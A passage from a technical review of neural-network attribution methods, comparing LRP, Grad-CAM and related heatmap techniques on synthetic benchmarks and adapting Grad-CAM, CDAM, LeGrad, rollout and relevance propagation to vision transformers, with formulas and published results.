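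The classifiers also weren't very accurate. The trained networks reached 83% and 80% accuracy, but a network could reach about 75% by calling everyone healthy, because about 75% of the people in each dataset counted as healthy.

The researchers repeated the main tests with a 3D DenseNet-121 and found the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of ResNet-50. But DenseNet-121 also ends in a coarse grid and global average pooling, so the test can't rule out resolution as the cause. The researchers didn't test any transformers.

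Someone could test whether regression or the type of image causes the failures by training a network to predict a quantity from photographs, such as the size of a small object. If LRP and Grad-CAM also failed on photographs, brain scans wouldn't be the main problem.

### Benchmarks with known contributions

Synthetic data can provide a stricter test, because the researcher can choose a formula that determines exactly how much each input contributes. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The temperatures were deviations from the average. The output was a sum of separate functions, one for each point:

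$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i), \qquad C_i(0) = 0.$$

With a baseline of zero, point $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$. Each function $C_i$ consisted of several straight segments with different slopes, so the task wasn't linear. A fully connected network reached an R² above 0.99, while linear regression reached 0.65.

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions across 100,000 test maps. The correlation for SmoothGrad was close to zero.

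The two tests measure different things, so this result need not contradict the brain study. At a point that is colder than average, the input is negative, so the gradient and the contribution usually have opposite signs. About half the points on a map are colder than average, so the agreements and disagreements in sign largely cancel.

Siegel and colleagues discarded the signs of the heatmap values and tested only whether the heatmaps highlighted the right place, for which sensitivity is often enough. Their results support using SmoothGrad to locate the regions a network responds to, but not reading its values as the number of years each region added to a predicted age.

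The positive-only LRP rule also did poorly on the temperature maps. It gave every point the same sign as the prediction, so in one example it showed the Atlantic raising the output when the region had lowered it. Because this experiment didn't use brain scans, the result suggests that the rule itself is a problem in regression. However, the network had no convolutional layers, so the benchmark can't test Grad-CAM.

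In a follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a CNN to decide whether circular or square frames covered more of an image, and LRP did much better. The task is classification, but the sign still matters because frames can raise or lower the score for a class. In the examples they examined, LRP's positive-only rule had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true contributions. Using that rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers raised the correlation to 0.8 to 0.9, the highest of any method tested.

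Two of the LRP versions in the brain study used almost the same combination and produced many false positives. One possible reason is that this CNN had three fully connected layers in which the basic rule could separate positive from negative evidence, while ResNet-50 has only one.

The background also made the test easier. Every pixel outside the frames was zero, and these rules never assign relevance to a zero pixel, so false positives in the background were impossible. To test the effect of the zero pixels, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. The frames were now zero, and most LRP rules assigned relevance only around their edges. The version with a flat rule in the first layer gave results similar to those before the change. The flat rule also reduced LRP's errors on brain scans.

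### Forecasts from known equations

For the chaotic forecasts in their comparison of LRP rules, Higgs and colleagues used a known physical system, Lorenz-63, instead of an invented formula. Scientists often use its three equations as a simple model of unpredictable weather. A small network with three hidden layers learned to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead, with an R² of 0.9999.

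Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how strongly each variable should affect the forecast. They made three references by putting the true derivatives into the formulas for plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They then compared these references with the results of applying those three methods, three LRP rules and Shapley values to the network.

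Each method agreed best with the reference for its own type of explanation. When only magnitudes were compared, correlations with the matching reference were between 0.86 and 0.99, except for the positive-only LRP rule. Correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 when contribution methods were compared with the wrong type of contribution reference. As in the temperature benchmark, plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with gradient times input and the LRP results when signs were kept.

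The explanations matched the equations worst where the forecasts were most accurate. In the stable parts of the system, small errors don't grow much, so a network can forecast well even if it responds to the inputs incorrectly.

But this doesn't make the explanations unfaithful. The references describe the real system, while a plain gradient is by definition the network's response to a small change. If the two differ, the network has learned the wrong response and the gradient shows it correctly. The experiment therefore tests what the network learned more than which explanation method is faithful.

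The test also provides little evidence about how well heatmaps locate things in images, because the network had only three inputs and no convolutional layers, and the researchers couldn't run Grad-CAM on it. The difference between sensitivity and contribution still applies to large image networks, because it follows from the formulas. The warning about accuracy applies to them too. A network may predict brain age very well and still respond to a brain region in a way that doesn't match how the brain ages.

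## Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

The tests described so far used CNNs or small fully connected networks. Vision transformers (ViTs) raise a more basic problem because they lack the layer that Grad-CAM normally uses. Grad-CAM needs a grid of positions with several channels at each one, which the last convolutional layer of a CNN provides. Every ViT layer holds tokens, attention maps and several intermediate results. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that none of these is plainly "the feature map", so anyone who runs Grad-CAM on a ViT has to choose one.

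### Where to read the features

Wall and colleagues describe six candidates in each layer. The sizes below are for ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16 by 16 pixel patches) and a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| Place in layer $\ell$ | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens entering attention | $\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})$ | 197 × 768 |
| Attention maps | One per head | 12 maps of 197 × 197 |
| Output of each head | Attention map times value vectors | 12 arrays of 197 × 64 |
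| Normalised tokens entering the MLP | $\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)$ | 197 × 768 |
| Output of the MLP | $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))$ | 197 × 768 |
| Output of the layer | $z_\ell$ | 197 × 768 |

Four of these have the same shape, so the same code runs on any of them without an error, even though the heatmaps differ. In all four, Grad-CAM treats each token as a position and each of its 768 entries as a channel. An attention map has no such channels, so researchers usually take the class token's row, which has one weight per patch, and treat the 12 heads as channels.

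The user also has to choose one of the 12 layers and decide which gradients to compute the channel weights from. They can average the gradient over the 196 patch tokens, as Grad-CAM does over the cells of a feature map, or use only the gradient at the class token.

Using Grad-CAM with attention maps or head outputs also requires choosing how to combine the heads. If a patch has a value of 3 in one head and −2 in another, adding the heads before applying the ReLU gives 1, while applying the ReLU to each head and then adding gives 3.

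Finally, the software turns the sequence into a picture by dropping the class token and arranging the remaining 196 values in 14 rows of 14, in the order the network cut up the image. This puts each token's value back where its patch was, but it can't undo the mixing between tokens. Reading the normalised tokens before attention avoids only the current layer's mixing, because from the second layer on, earlier attention steps have already mixed the patches.

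### Two versions in full

Number the class token 0 and the patch tokens 1 to 196. For a token-feature version, let $F_{ik}$ be entry $k$ of normalised token $i$ as it enters the attention step of the chosen layer. The weights and the map are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad M_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{768}\alpha_k F_{ik}\Big).$$

The value $M_1$ goes in the top-left cell of the grid, $M_{14}$ at the end of the first row and $M_{15}$ at the start of the second. The software then enlarges the grid by a factor of 16 and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1.

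For an attention-map version, let $A^h_{ij}$ be the weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ in head $h$ of the last layer. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, use this formula as one of their baselines, apart from a constant that disappears in the rescaling:

$$w_h = \frac{1}{197^2}\sum_{i=0}^{196}\sum_{j=0}^{196}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^h_{ij}}, \qquad M_j = \sum_{h=1}^{12} w_h A^h_{0j}.$$

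Each head gets one weight for the whole image. The map's value at patch $j$ is the weighted sum, across heads, of the class token's attention to that patch, with no ReLU.

The first map depends on what the patch tokens contain, and the second depends on how much the class token draws on them.

Published adaptations vary even more than this. Wall and colleagues describe one for a lung-nodule classifier that averages the gradient over the entries of each token, which gives one weight per token instead of one per channel. Taken literally, their formula then sums the weighted tokens into one number per channel and none per patch, so there is nothing to lay over the image. The software must do something else, but it isn't clear from the formula what that is.

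### Why the last layer's output gives a blank map

The usual advice for a CNN is to read the last convolutional layer, so the output of the last layer looks like the obvious choice for a ViT. But the classifier in a standard ViT reads only the class token. If $L$ is the last layer, the score is

$$y^c = w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_{L,0}) + b_c.$$

No patch token appears in this formula, so

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_{L,i}} = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 196.$$

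Every channel weight $\alpha_k$ is then an average of 196 zeros, so the heatmap is zero everywhere. Rescaling it to between 0 and 1 means dividing zero by zero. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, documentation for an image-classification library, warns against choosing this layer for the same reason.

Most of the other places in the last layer have the same problem. The MLP and its normalisation process each token separately, and the residual connections only add a token to itself. A head's output for patch token $i$ also goes only to token $i$. The patch tokens can reach the class token only in the attention step, which computes

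$$z'_{L,0} = z_{L-1,0} + \sum_h W_h \sum_{j=0}^{196} A^h_{0j}\,v^h_j,$$

where $v^h_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and $W_h$ is head $h$'s part of a learned output matrix (leaving out its bias). Patch token $j$ affects this sum through its value vector and through its key, which helps set the weight $A^h_{0j}$. The network computes both from the normalised token that enters the attention step. Reading features there therefore gives nonzero gradients even in the last layer, and the popular library pytorch-grad-cam does so, according to Wall and colleagues.

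Grad-CAM can also use the class token's row of the attention map, and *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses that row for its Grad-CAM baseline. The other 196 rows have zero gradient in the last layer.

Taking the channel weights from the class token's gradient only hides the problem. That gradient isn't zero, so multiplying it by the final patch tokens produces a heatmap, perhaps a convincing one. But replacing those patch tokens with random numbers wouldn't change the prediction. Cheng (2025) adds that the other tokens in the last layer are untrained, because only the class token goes on to the classifier. The heatmap has the same fault as the CNN heatmaps that highlighted an animal in a part of the image with no connection to the output. Multiplying each patch token by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does with cells, would correctly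 give zero.

A last-layer heatmap also leaves out the term $z_{L-1,0}$ in the attention formula. This term is the class token from the previous layer, and it carries all the image information added to it so far. The software drops the class token and keeps only the patch tokens, so the heatmap omits that information. If most of the evidence had entered the class token by the tenth layer, a heatmap from the twelfth would miss it.

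### Networks that average their patch tokens

Some vision transformers have no class token and average the patch tokens instead. Suppose the network normalises the final tokens, averages them and applies a linear layer. Writing $T_{ik}$ for the normalised entries and $N$ for the number of tokens, the score is

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_{ik}.$$

This is the formula for a CNN with global average pooling, with tokens in place of cells. The gradient is again the same at every token, and the map's values before the ReLU sum to $y - b$. The last layer is now a good place to read features, even for a regression network, although each share still belongs to a token and not strictly to a patch.

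If the network averages the tokens and then normalises the result, the gradient is still the same at every token, but the map before the ReLU adds up to zero whatever the prediction is. This happens because doubling the average token leaves its layer-normalised version unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the software adds to prevent division by zero. You can avoid this by computing the map from the normalised tokens that enter the last attention step, where each patch still has its own token.

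Other networks replace the class token with an attentional pooler, a learned query that collects information from the final patch tokens through one more attention step. The final patch tokens then also have nonzero gradients.

### One name for more than a hundred maps

Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM-style maps for a single ViT-B/16. Twelve layers, six places and two sources for the gradient give 144 combinations, and the raw attention map of each layer adds 12 more. A few of these are blank for the reason above, but different ways of combining heads would increase the total.

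They computed these maps for one photograph of a terrier that the network had classified correctly. Some highlighted the dog, some the surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Maps from the middle layers often looked more plausible than those from the last. One photograph can't show which settings are best, and they don't claim it does. The danger is that someone could try several settings and publish the map that looks most convincing, and readers would have no way of knowing.

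To find out how often papers specify their choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 and kept papers from three publicly accessible sources. This left about 550 candidates, of which 175 had applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a ViT. They sorted these by what the papers cited:

| What the paper cited for its heatmaps | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM or other methods for CNNs | 101 | 58% |
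| A justification of its own, or earlier work whose adaptation it used | 26 | 15% |
| Work with an adaptation, without saying that it used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduced or specified their own adaptation, each different from the others. Six of these adaptations use token features and seven use attention maps. Even among these 13 papers, five don't state exactly where in the layer the features come from.

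The other 13 papers reused an existing adaptation, and eight of them took it from ALBEF, a model that matches images with text. One of ALBEF's two versions uses the attention from words to image patches in the third layer of the part that combines text and image. It takes the gradient of the matching score and averages the result over heads and words. The map explains why an image fits a sentence, so the method isn't ready-made for an ordinary classifier or a network that predicts age.

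Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations, 23 used them as part of a larger system (for example, to produce a first outline of an object), and 17 used them for measurements. In the 40 papers in the last two groups, an unstated choice of layer could change the results as well as the figures.

The percentages apply to this collection of papers, not to all research on ViTs. The sample covers only the CVF collection of computer-vision conference papers, the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal *IEEE Access*, so it misses most medical journals. The search relied on keywords and included only part of 2026. The researchers defined both terms broadly. "Grad-CAM" included relatives such as LayerCAM and Score-CAM, and "ViT" included ten hybrids with convolutional layers, where the original method may apply without changes. The researchers had to infer some details from unclear descriptions,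 and some authors may have used well-defined code that they didn't describe.

The audit also measures how completely papers report their methods, which doesn't establish whether their heatmaps are faithful.

### CDAM: keeping each token's own gradient

Some researchers have designed gradient methods specifically for transformers. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, multiply each normalised token entering the last attention step by its own gradient:

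$$S_i = \sum_k F_{ik}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}}.$$

Brocki and colleagues call the result a class-discriminative attention map (CDAM). It uses HiResCAM's formula with tokens in place of cells. It doesn't average over positions or apply a ReLU, so a patch can count against the class. That makes it a natural candidate for regression. They also ran it on a ViT that predicts properties of lung nodules.

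They report that normalised tokens gave far better results than unnormalised ones, but don't explain why. The scale argument from the previous section would explain it. In the last layer, a patch token can affect the output only after normalisation, so making the token slightly longer or shorter doesn't change the output. Multiplying the unnormalised token by its gradient therefore gives zero for every patch, and what remained in their maps was probably numerical error.

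Brocki and colleagues also noticed that patches with zero attention always got a CDAM value of zero, and write that they have no theoretical argument for this. The derivative of the softmax provides one. For a single head, let $e_i = \partial y^c/\partial A_{0i}$ be the effect of extra attention to token $i$, let $\bar e = \sum_m A_{0m}e_m$ be the attention-weighted average of these effects, and let $s_i$ be the token's attention score before the softmax. Leaving out bias terms, CDAM equals

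$$S_i = A_{0i}\,\big[\,e_i + s_i\,(e_i - \bar e)\,\big].$$

The first term is token $i$'s contribution through its value vector. The second appears because the token's key affects how the class token divides its attention. Both contain the factor $A_{0i}$, so both are zero when that attention weight is zero. The paper's simplified formula keeps only the first term, assuming the rest cancels. In general it doesn't, so a CDAM value isn't simply attention times relevance.

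To test the method, the researchers blurred pixels in order of their heatmap score and recorded the class score. Their fidelity measure is the area between two curves, one for blurring the least important pixels first and one for the most important first. They used a small ViT with 8 by 8 patches and two sets of 1,000 ImageNet images. For images with several objects, they also measured how much the fidelity dropped when the heatmap came from the wrong object's class. Higher is better in every column:

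| Method | Fidelity, several objects | Drop with the wrong class | Fidelity, random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 643 | 681 | 733 |
| CDAM | 632 | 739 | 623 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | 708 | 753 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 823 | 890 |

Plain CDAM distinguished classes a little better than Grad-CAM, but its fidelity was slightly lower on one set and clearly lower on the other. The large gain came from Smooth CDAM, which adds noise to the tokens 50 times and averages the results. Brocki and colleagues chose the amount of noise by its performance on 200 validation images. They didn't test Grad-CAM with the same smoothing, so it's unclear how much of the gain is due to CDAM itself. CDAM had a clearer lead in a second test, which blurred random squares and compared each change in the score with the sum of the heatmap inside that square. CDAM scored 12.2 on the images with several objects,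 against 8.6 for Grad-CAM.

The description of the Grad-CAM baseline is also ambiguous in the way the audit found. The paper describes the baseline as taking gradients at "the outputs of the final attention layer". Taken literally, this would give a zero gradient for every patch and a blank map. Since Grad-CAM scored well, the software must have read the features somewhere else or included the class token's gradient.

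### LeGrad: using the gradient alone

Bousselham and colleagues work with attention maps but leave the attention weights out of the heatmap. LeGrad takes the gradient of a score with respect to the attention map in each layer, sets negative values to zero, and averages over the heads and over all the tokens doing the attending:

$$E^\ell_j = \frac{1}{12 \times 197}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{i=0}^{196}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial s^\ell}{\partial A^{\ell,h}_{ij}}\Big).$$

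The final heatmap is the average of $E^\ell_j$ over the layers. One reason to drop the attention weights is that raw attention often peaks on a few background patches, which can dominate any map that includes those weights.

To see how this differs from other ways of using attention, suppose a single head in the last layer can attend to only three patches. The gradient for each patch is how much the score would rise per unit of extra attention to that patch.

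| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the class token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient | 2 | 10 | −3 |
| Attention times gradient | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Attention-map Grad-CAM | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Gradient with ReLU, as in LeGrad | 2 | 10 | 0 |

If the later steps are roughly linear, attention times gradient is what each patch added to the score through its value vector. Grad-CAM instead takes the average of the three gradients, which is 3, and uses it as the head's weight at every patch. Patch C then looks three times as important as patch B, although C lowered the score. Grad-CAM makes the same averaging error in CNNs, where it averages over channels instead of heads. LeGrad gets the sign of C right but ranks B far above A, because it ignores how little attention B received.

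LeGrad is therefore a measure of sensitivity. In a supplement to the conference version of *LeGrad*, Bousselham (2025) defends the choice with a first-order approximation: a small change in the attention map changes the score by the gradient times that change. The approximation is correct, but it describes how more attention would change the score rather than how the existing attention contributed to it.

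The second departure from the network's computation is that the score $s^\ell$ isn't the network's output. Bousselham and colleagues compute it by averaging all the tokens after layer $\ell$ and applying the final classifier to that average. This gives every patch token a nonzero gradient, even in the last layer. But a ViT that classifies from its class token never computes these averages, so the heatmap partly explains scores that play no role in the prediction.

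Even so, LeGrad did well in tests on the real networks. The researchers erased up to 90% of each image's pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. With a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, erasing the most important pixels first gave 15.2 for LeGrad and 26.9 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Erasing the least important first gave 54.7 for LeGrad and 43.2 for Grad-CAM, where higher is better. In the larger ViT-L/14, using a separate score for each layer gave better results on these tests than using only the last layer's score. The larger models also needed more layers in the average than ViT-B/16, which the researchers take as a sign that large networks collect information in the class token over more layers.

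They also tested whether Grad-CAM should include the class token when it averages the gradients. They used a ViT-B/16 that compares images with text. They had tried Grad-CAM on different layers and found that the eighth of the 12 worked best.

| Method | Overlap with labelled points | Erasing least important first (higher is better) | Erasing most important first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
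| Grad-CAM with the class token | 8.7 | 45.3 | 22.9 |
| Grad-CAM without it | 8.2 | 41.3 | 24.2 |
| Grad-CAM with it, averaged over layers | 9.5 | 45.3 | 22.5 |
| LeGrad | 48.4 | 52.3 | 14.0 |

Keeping the class token improved results slightly on every measure, though the researchers consider both options valid. The choice matters little in a middle layer, because the patch tokens have their own gradients there. At the last layer's output they have none, so dropping the class token would leave no map.

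The overlap column exaggerates LeGrad's lead. To compute overlap, the researchers rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and counted everything above 0.5 as the object. A heatmap with one extreme peak can score poorly on this measure even if it ranks the patches well. The erasing tests use only the ranking, and LeGrad's lead on them is much smaller, though still substantial.

### FocusViT: attention times gradient in selected layers

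*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) brings the attention weights back into the calculation. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, applies a ReLU and sums the results across heads and layers. In the three-patch example, this gives 1.2, 1.0 and 0, so the two positive contributions keep their proportions within a head.

FocusViT changes the relative contributions of the heads by giving each one an extra weight according to the total size of its gradients. The product already includes those gradients, so a head whose gradients are twice as large counts four times as much. The method also skips the early layers, which the researchers consider noisy, and picks the starting layer by maximising a faithfulness score, such as deletion or insertion, on a validation set.

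The formula has a sign problem because it uses the gradient of the loss, and the loss falls as the evidence for the correct class grows. If this is the ordinary training loss, the ReLU keeps the attention that counts against the class. Elsewhere the paper refers to sensitivity to the class scores, so the software may well use those, but someone who implemented the printed formula could get the opposite map.

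Ali and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Base on five sets of photographs and measured faithfulness correlation, which compares heatmap values with the change in the output when parts of the image are altered. FocusViT had the highest value of six methods on all five sets:

| Photographs | Grad-CAM | FocusViT |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Dogs | 0 | 0.034 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.021 | 0.050 |
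| Caltech-101 objects | 0.009 | 0.156 |
| Pets | 0.020 | 0.064 |

A perfect score would be 1, so even the best result is weak, and on the flowers the advantage over Grad-CAM is tiny. On the dogs, Grad-CAM and a second method, attention rollout, both scored exactly zero, which looks more like a failed run than a measurement. The paper also describes a search for FocusViT's starting layer but none for Grad-CAM's best layer. In Bousselham and colleagues' tests, the best layer for Grad-CAM was well before the last.

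The claim that FocusViT gives sharper heatmaps is harder to accept. Ali and colleagues define sparseness as how concentrated a heatmap is, but count lower values as better. On the flowers, FocusViT scored 0.12 and Grad-CAM 0.55, so by that definition FocusViT's heatmaps were more spread out than Grad-CAM's.

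## Relevance propagation through attention layers

Grad-CAM, CDAM and LeGrad analyze each attention layer separately. But information from a patch can also reach the class token in several steps. For example, it can pass to a second patch in layer 3 and from there to the class token in layer 9. Tracing such routes requires combining the layers. Attention rollout does this with the attention weights alone, while a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf also uses gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

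### Why a large attention weight can mean little

Attention weights don't reflect the length of the value vectors they multiply, so a weight of 0.6 on a very short vector can add less than a weight of 0.1 on a long one. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both in BERT, a transformer for text. The markers that separate two passages received very large weights, but their vectors were so short that they added little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for these markers and only −0.06 for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues see this as support for an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. A heatmap of attention weights would then be brightest at markers that added little to the head's output.

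*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention weights in other text models. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that led to almost the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) disputes their conclusion, partly because they searched for alternative weights separately for each text and because a prediction may have more than one valid explanation. For heatmaps, the weak correlations are the bigger problem, since a heatmap is supposed to rank parts of the input by importance.

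### Attention rollout

Because attention mixes the tokens, a last-layer weight on "patch 50" no longer refers only to patch 50. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for this by multiplying the attention maps of all the layers. For a ViT with 12 layers, their method computes

$$\hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac12\,\bar A^{\ell} + \tfrac12\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{12}\hat A^{11}\cdots \hat A^{1}.$$

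Here $\bar A^\ell$ is the attention map of layer $\ell$ averaged over its heads, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The heatmap is the class token's row of the result, without the entry for the class token itself.

Multiplying the layers' attention matrices sums the contributions of every route from a patch to the class token. Suppose the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and patch 1 gives patch 2 a weight of 0.5 in the first. After halving, these weights are 0.3 and 0.25, so this route adds $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$ to the score of patch 2.

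Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the prediction changed. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that judged the sentiment of sentences, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and both correlations were low (0.09 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout).

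Rollout's formula includes neither the classifier nor its output, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" are identical. Rollout would likewise produce a single map for a network that predicts both age and brain volume from the same class token. The map also has no negative values, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it.

Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. If a layer's attention step adds only a small correction to a token, half the weight is far too much. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to a transformer for regression, therefore treats the result as a description of the attention maps, not of how the tokens change.

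Some newer designs have no attention map that links a class token to the whole image, so *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) could use rollout on only one of the seven transformers in its benchmark.

### Keeping only positive contributions

Chefer and colleagues wanted a map that depends on the class and takes the whole network into account. They start with a relevance of 1 for the class they want to explain and 0 for every other class, then pass it backwards with LRP, which divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In layers with learned weights, they use only the contributions that aren't negative:

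$$R_j = \sum_{i\,:\,x_jw_{ji}\ge 0}\; \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'\,:\,x_{j'}w_{j'i}\ge 0} x_{j'}w_{j'i}}\;R_i.$$

An older positive-only rule for ReLU networks keeps only positive activations and positive weights. This misses some positive contributions in a ViT, which uses GELU, a smoother function that can output slightly negative values. For example, an activation of −0.1 with a weight of −3 contributes +0.3. The new rule keeps this contribution, but the older rule would drop it because both factors are negative. Both rules discard evidence that lowered a neuron's activation, and discarding that evidence made positive-only LRP unreliable in the regression benchmarks.

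### Where attention and residual connections break the rule

In an ordinary layer, the activations come from the image and the weights are fixed. An attention step multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both come from the image, so both should receive relevance. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product of 2 has a relevance of 1. The product would be zero if either factor were zero, so LRP gives each factor the full relevance of 1, and the total doubles to 2. Chefer and colleagues prove that the same doubling happens when whole matrices are multiplied.

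Residual connections cause a different problem. They add two vectors, $u$ and $v$, and LRP gives each entry of $u$ the share $u_j/(u_j+v_j)$. This preserves the total, but the shares become huge when $u_j$ and $v_j$ nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues illustrate this with exponentials. With exponents of 2 and 3, their example is

$$u = \begin{pmatrix} e^2 \\ e^3 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.4 \\ 20.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1-e^2 \\ 1-e^3 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -6.4 \\ -19.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

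Both entries of $u+v$ equal 1. If each has a relevance of 1, then $u$ receives 7.4 and 20.1, while $v$ receives −6.4 and −19.1. The four values still add up to 2, so conservation holds, but a relevance of 1 has been split into 20.1 and −19.1. With an exponent of 10, it would be split into about 22,000 and −22,000.

A single normalisation step deals with both problems. Let $S$ be the total relevance that arrives, and $S_u$ and $S_v$ the totals that LRP would give to $u$ and $v$. The method rescales the relevance of $u$ to

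$$\bar R^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\cdot\frac{S}{S_u},$$

and treats $v$ in the same way. After a matrix multiplication, $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $S$, so this simply halves everything. In the exponential example, $S_u$ is 27.5 and $S_v$ is −25.5. The entries of $u$ end up with 0.28 and 0.76, and those of $v$ with 0.24 and 0.72, which again add up to 2.

Chefer and colleagues prove that the normalised totals for $u$ and $v$ always lie between zero and $S$, which prevents the explosion. But this step also turns the entries of $v$ from negative to positive, so a branch that worked against the class can end up with positive relevance.

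### Combining relevance with gradients

The backward pass gives a relevance $R^{\ell,h}$ to the attention map of every head $h$ in every layer $\ell$. Chefer and colleagues multiply it, entry by entry, by the gradient of the class score with respect to that attention map. They then set negative products to zero, average over the $H$ heads and multiply the layers together as in rollout:

$$\bar A^{\ell} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{\ell,h}\odot R^{\ell,h}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{12}\bar A^{11}\cdots\bar A^{1}.$$

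The heatmap is the class token's row of $C$, again without the token's entry for itself. Because each class has its own gradients, "cat" and "dog" can now have different heatmaps.

A tiny network with one block, one head and three tokens is enough to see the calculation. Let each value vector have a single entry, and leave out the MLP and layer normalisation. The class token keeps 0.4 through the residual connection, and the score is the sum of this and the head's output:

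$$y = 0.4 + (0.2\times 1) + (0.5\times 4) + (0.3\times(-2)) = 2.0.$$

The starting relevance of 1 reaches the residual connection. The token's own content supplied 0.4 of the 2.0 and the head supplied 1.6, so they receive 0.2 and 0.8. The head's 0.8 then goes to the attention weights in proportion to their contributions, and the normalisation halves it. The gradient for each attention weight is the value it multiplies.

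| | Class token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value, and therefore gradient | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Relevance before normalisation | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Relevance after normalisation | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Gradient times relevance | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Patch 1 gets 2.0 in the heatmap and patch 2 gets 0.3. If there were another block below that passed information from patch 2 to patch 1 with an entry of 0.4, that route would add $2.0 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ to patch 2.

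The 0.3 for patch 2 is wrong, because this patch lowered the score. Its gradient and its relevance are both negative, so their product is positive and the ReLU keeps it. In this network, relevance is proportional to attention times gradient, so multiplying by the gradient again squares it and removes its sign. In a real transformer, value vectors have 64 entries per head, and relevance and gradients take different paths through the later layers. The signs of a patch's relevance and gradient can therefore also disagree, and the ReLU then sets the patch's value to zero. A positive value in the heatmap doesn't guarantee that the patch supported the class.

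The final formula also doesn't preserve the conservation that the normalisation protected. It multiplies by gradients, drops the negative products and adds identity matrices, so the heatmap's values don't add up to the output or to the starting relevance of 1. Even a change of unit can alter the heatmap's pattern. If a network's age prediction is converted from years to months, every gradient is multiplied by 12 but the identity matrices stay the same. Routes through several attention steps then gain weight relative to direct ones, although the predicted age is the same.

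### The original results on ViT-Base

Chefer and colleagues compared their method with five others on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They generated heatmaps for the class that the network predicted, erased between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also measured how well the heatmaps matched object outlines in 4,276 images.

| Method | Most relevant erased first (lower is better) | Least relevant erased first (higher is better) | Segmentation overlap (higher is better) |
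|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| LRP, last attention map only | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Plain LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |

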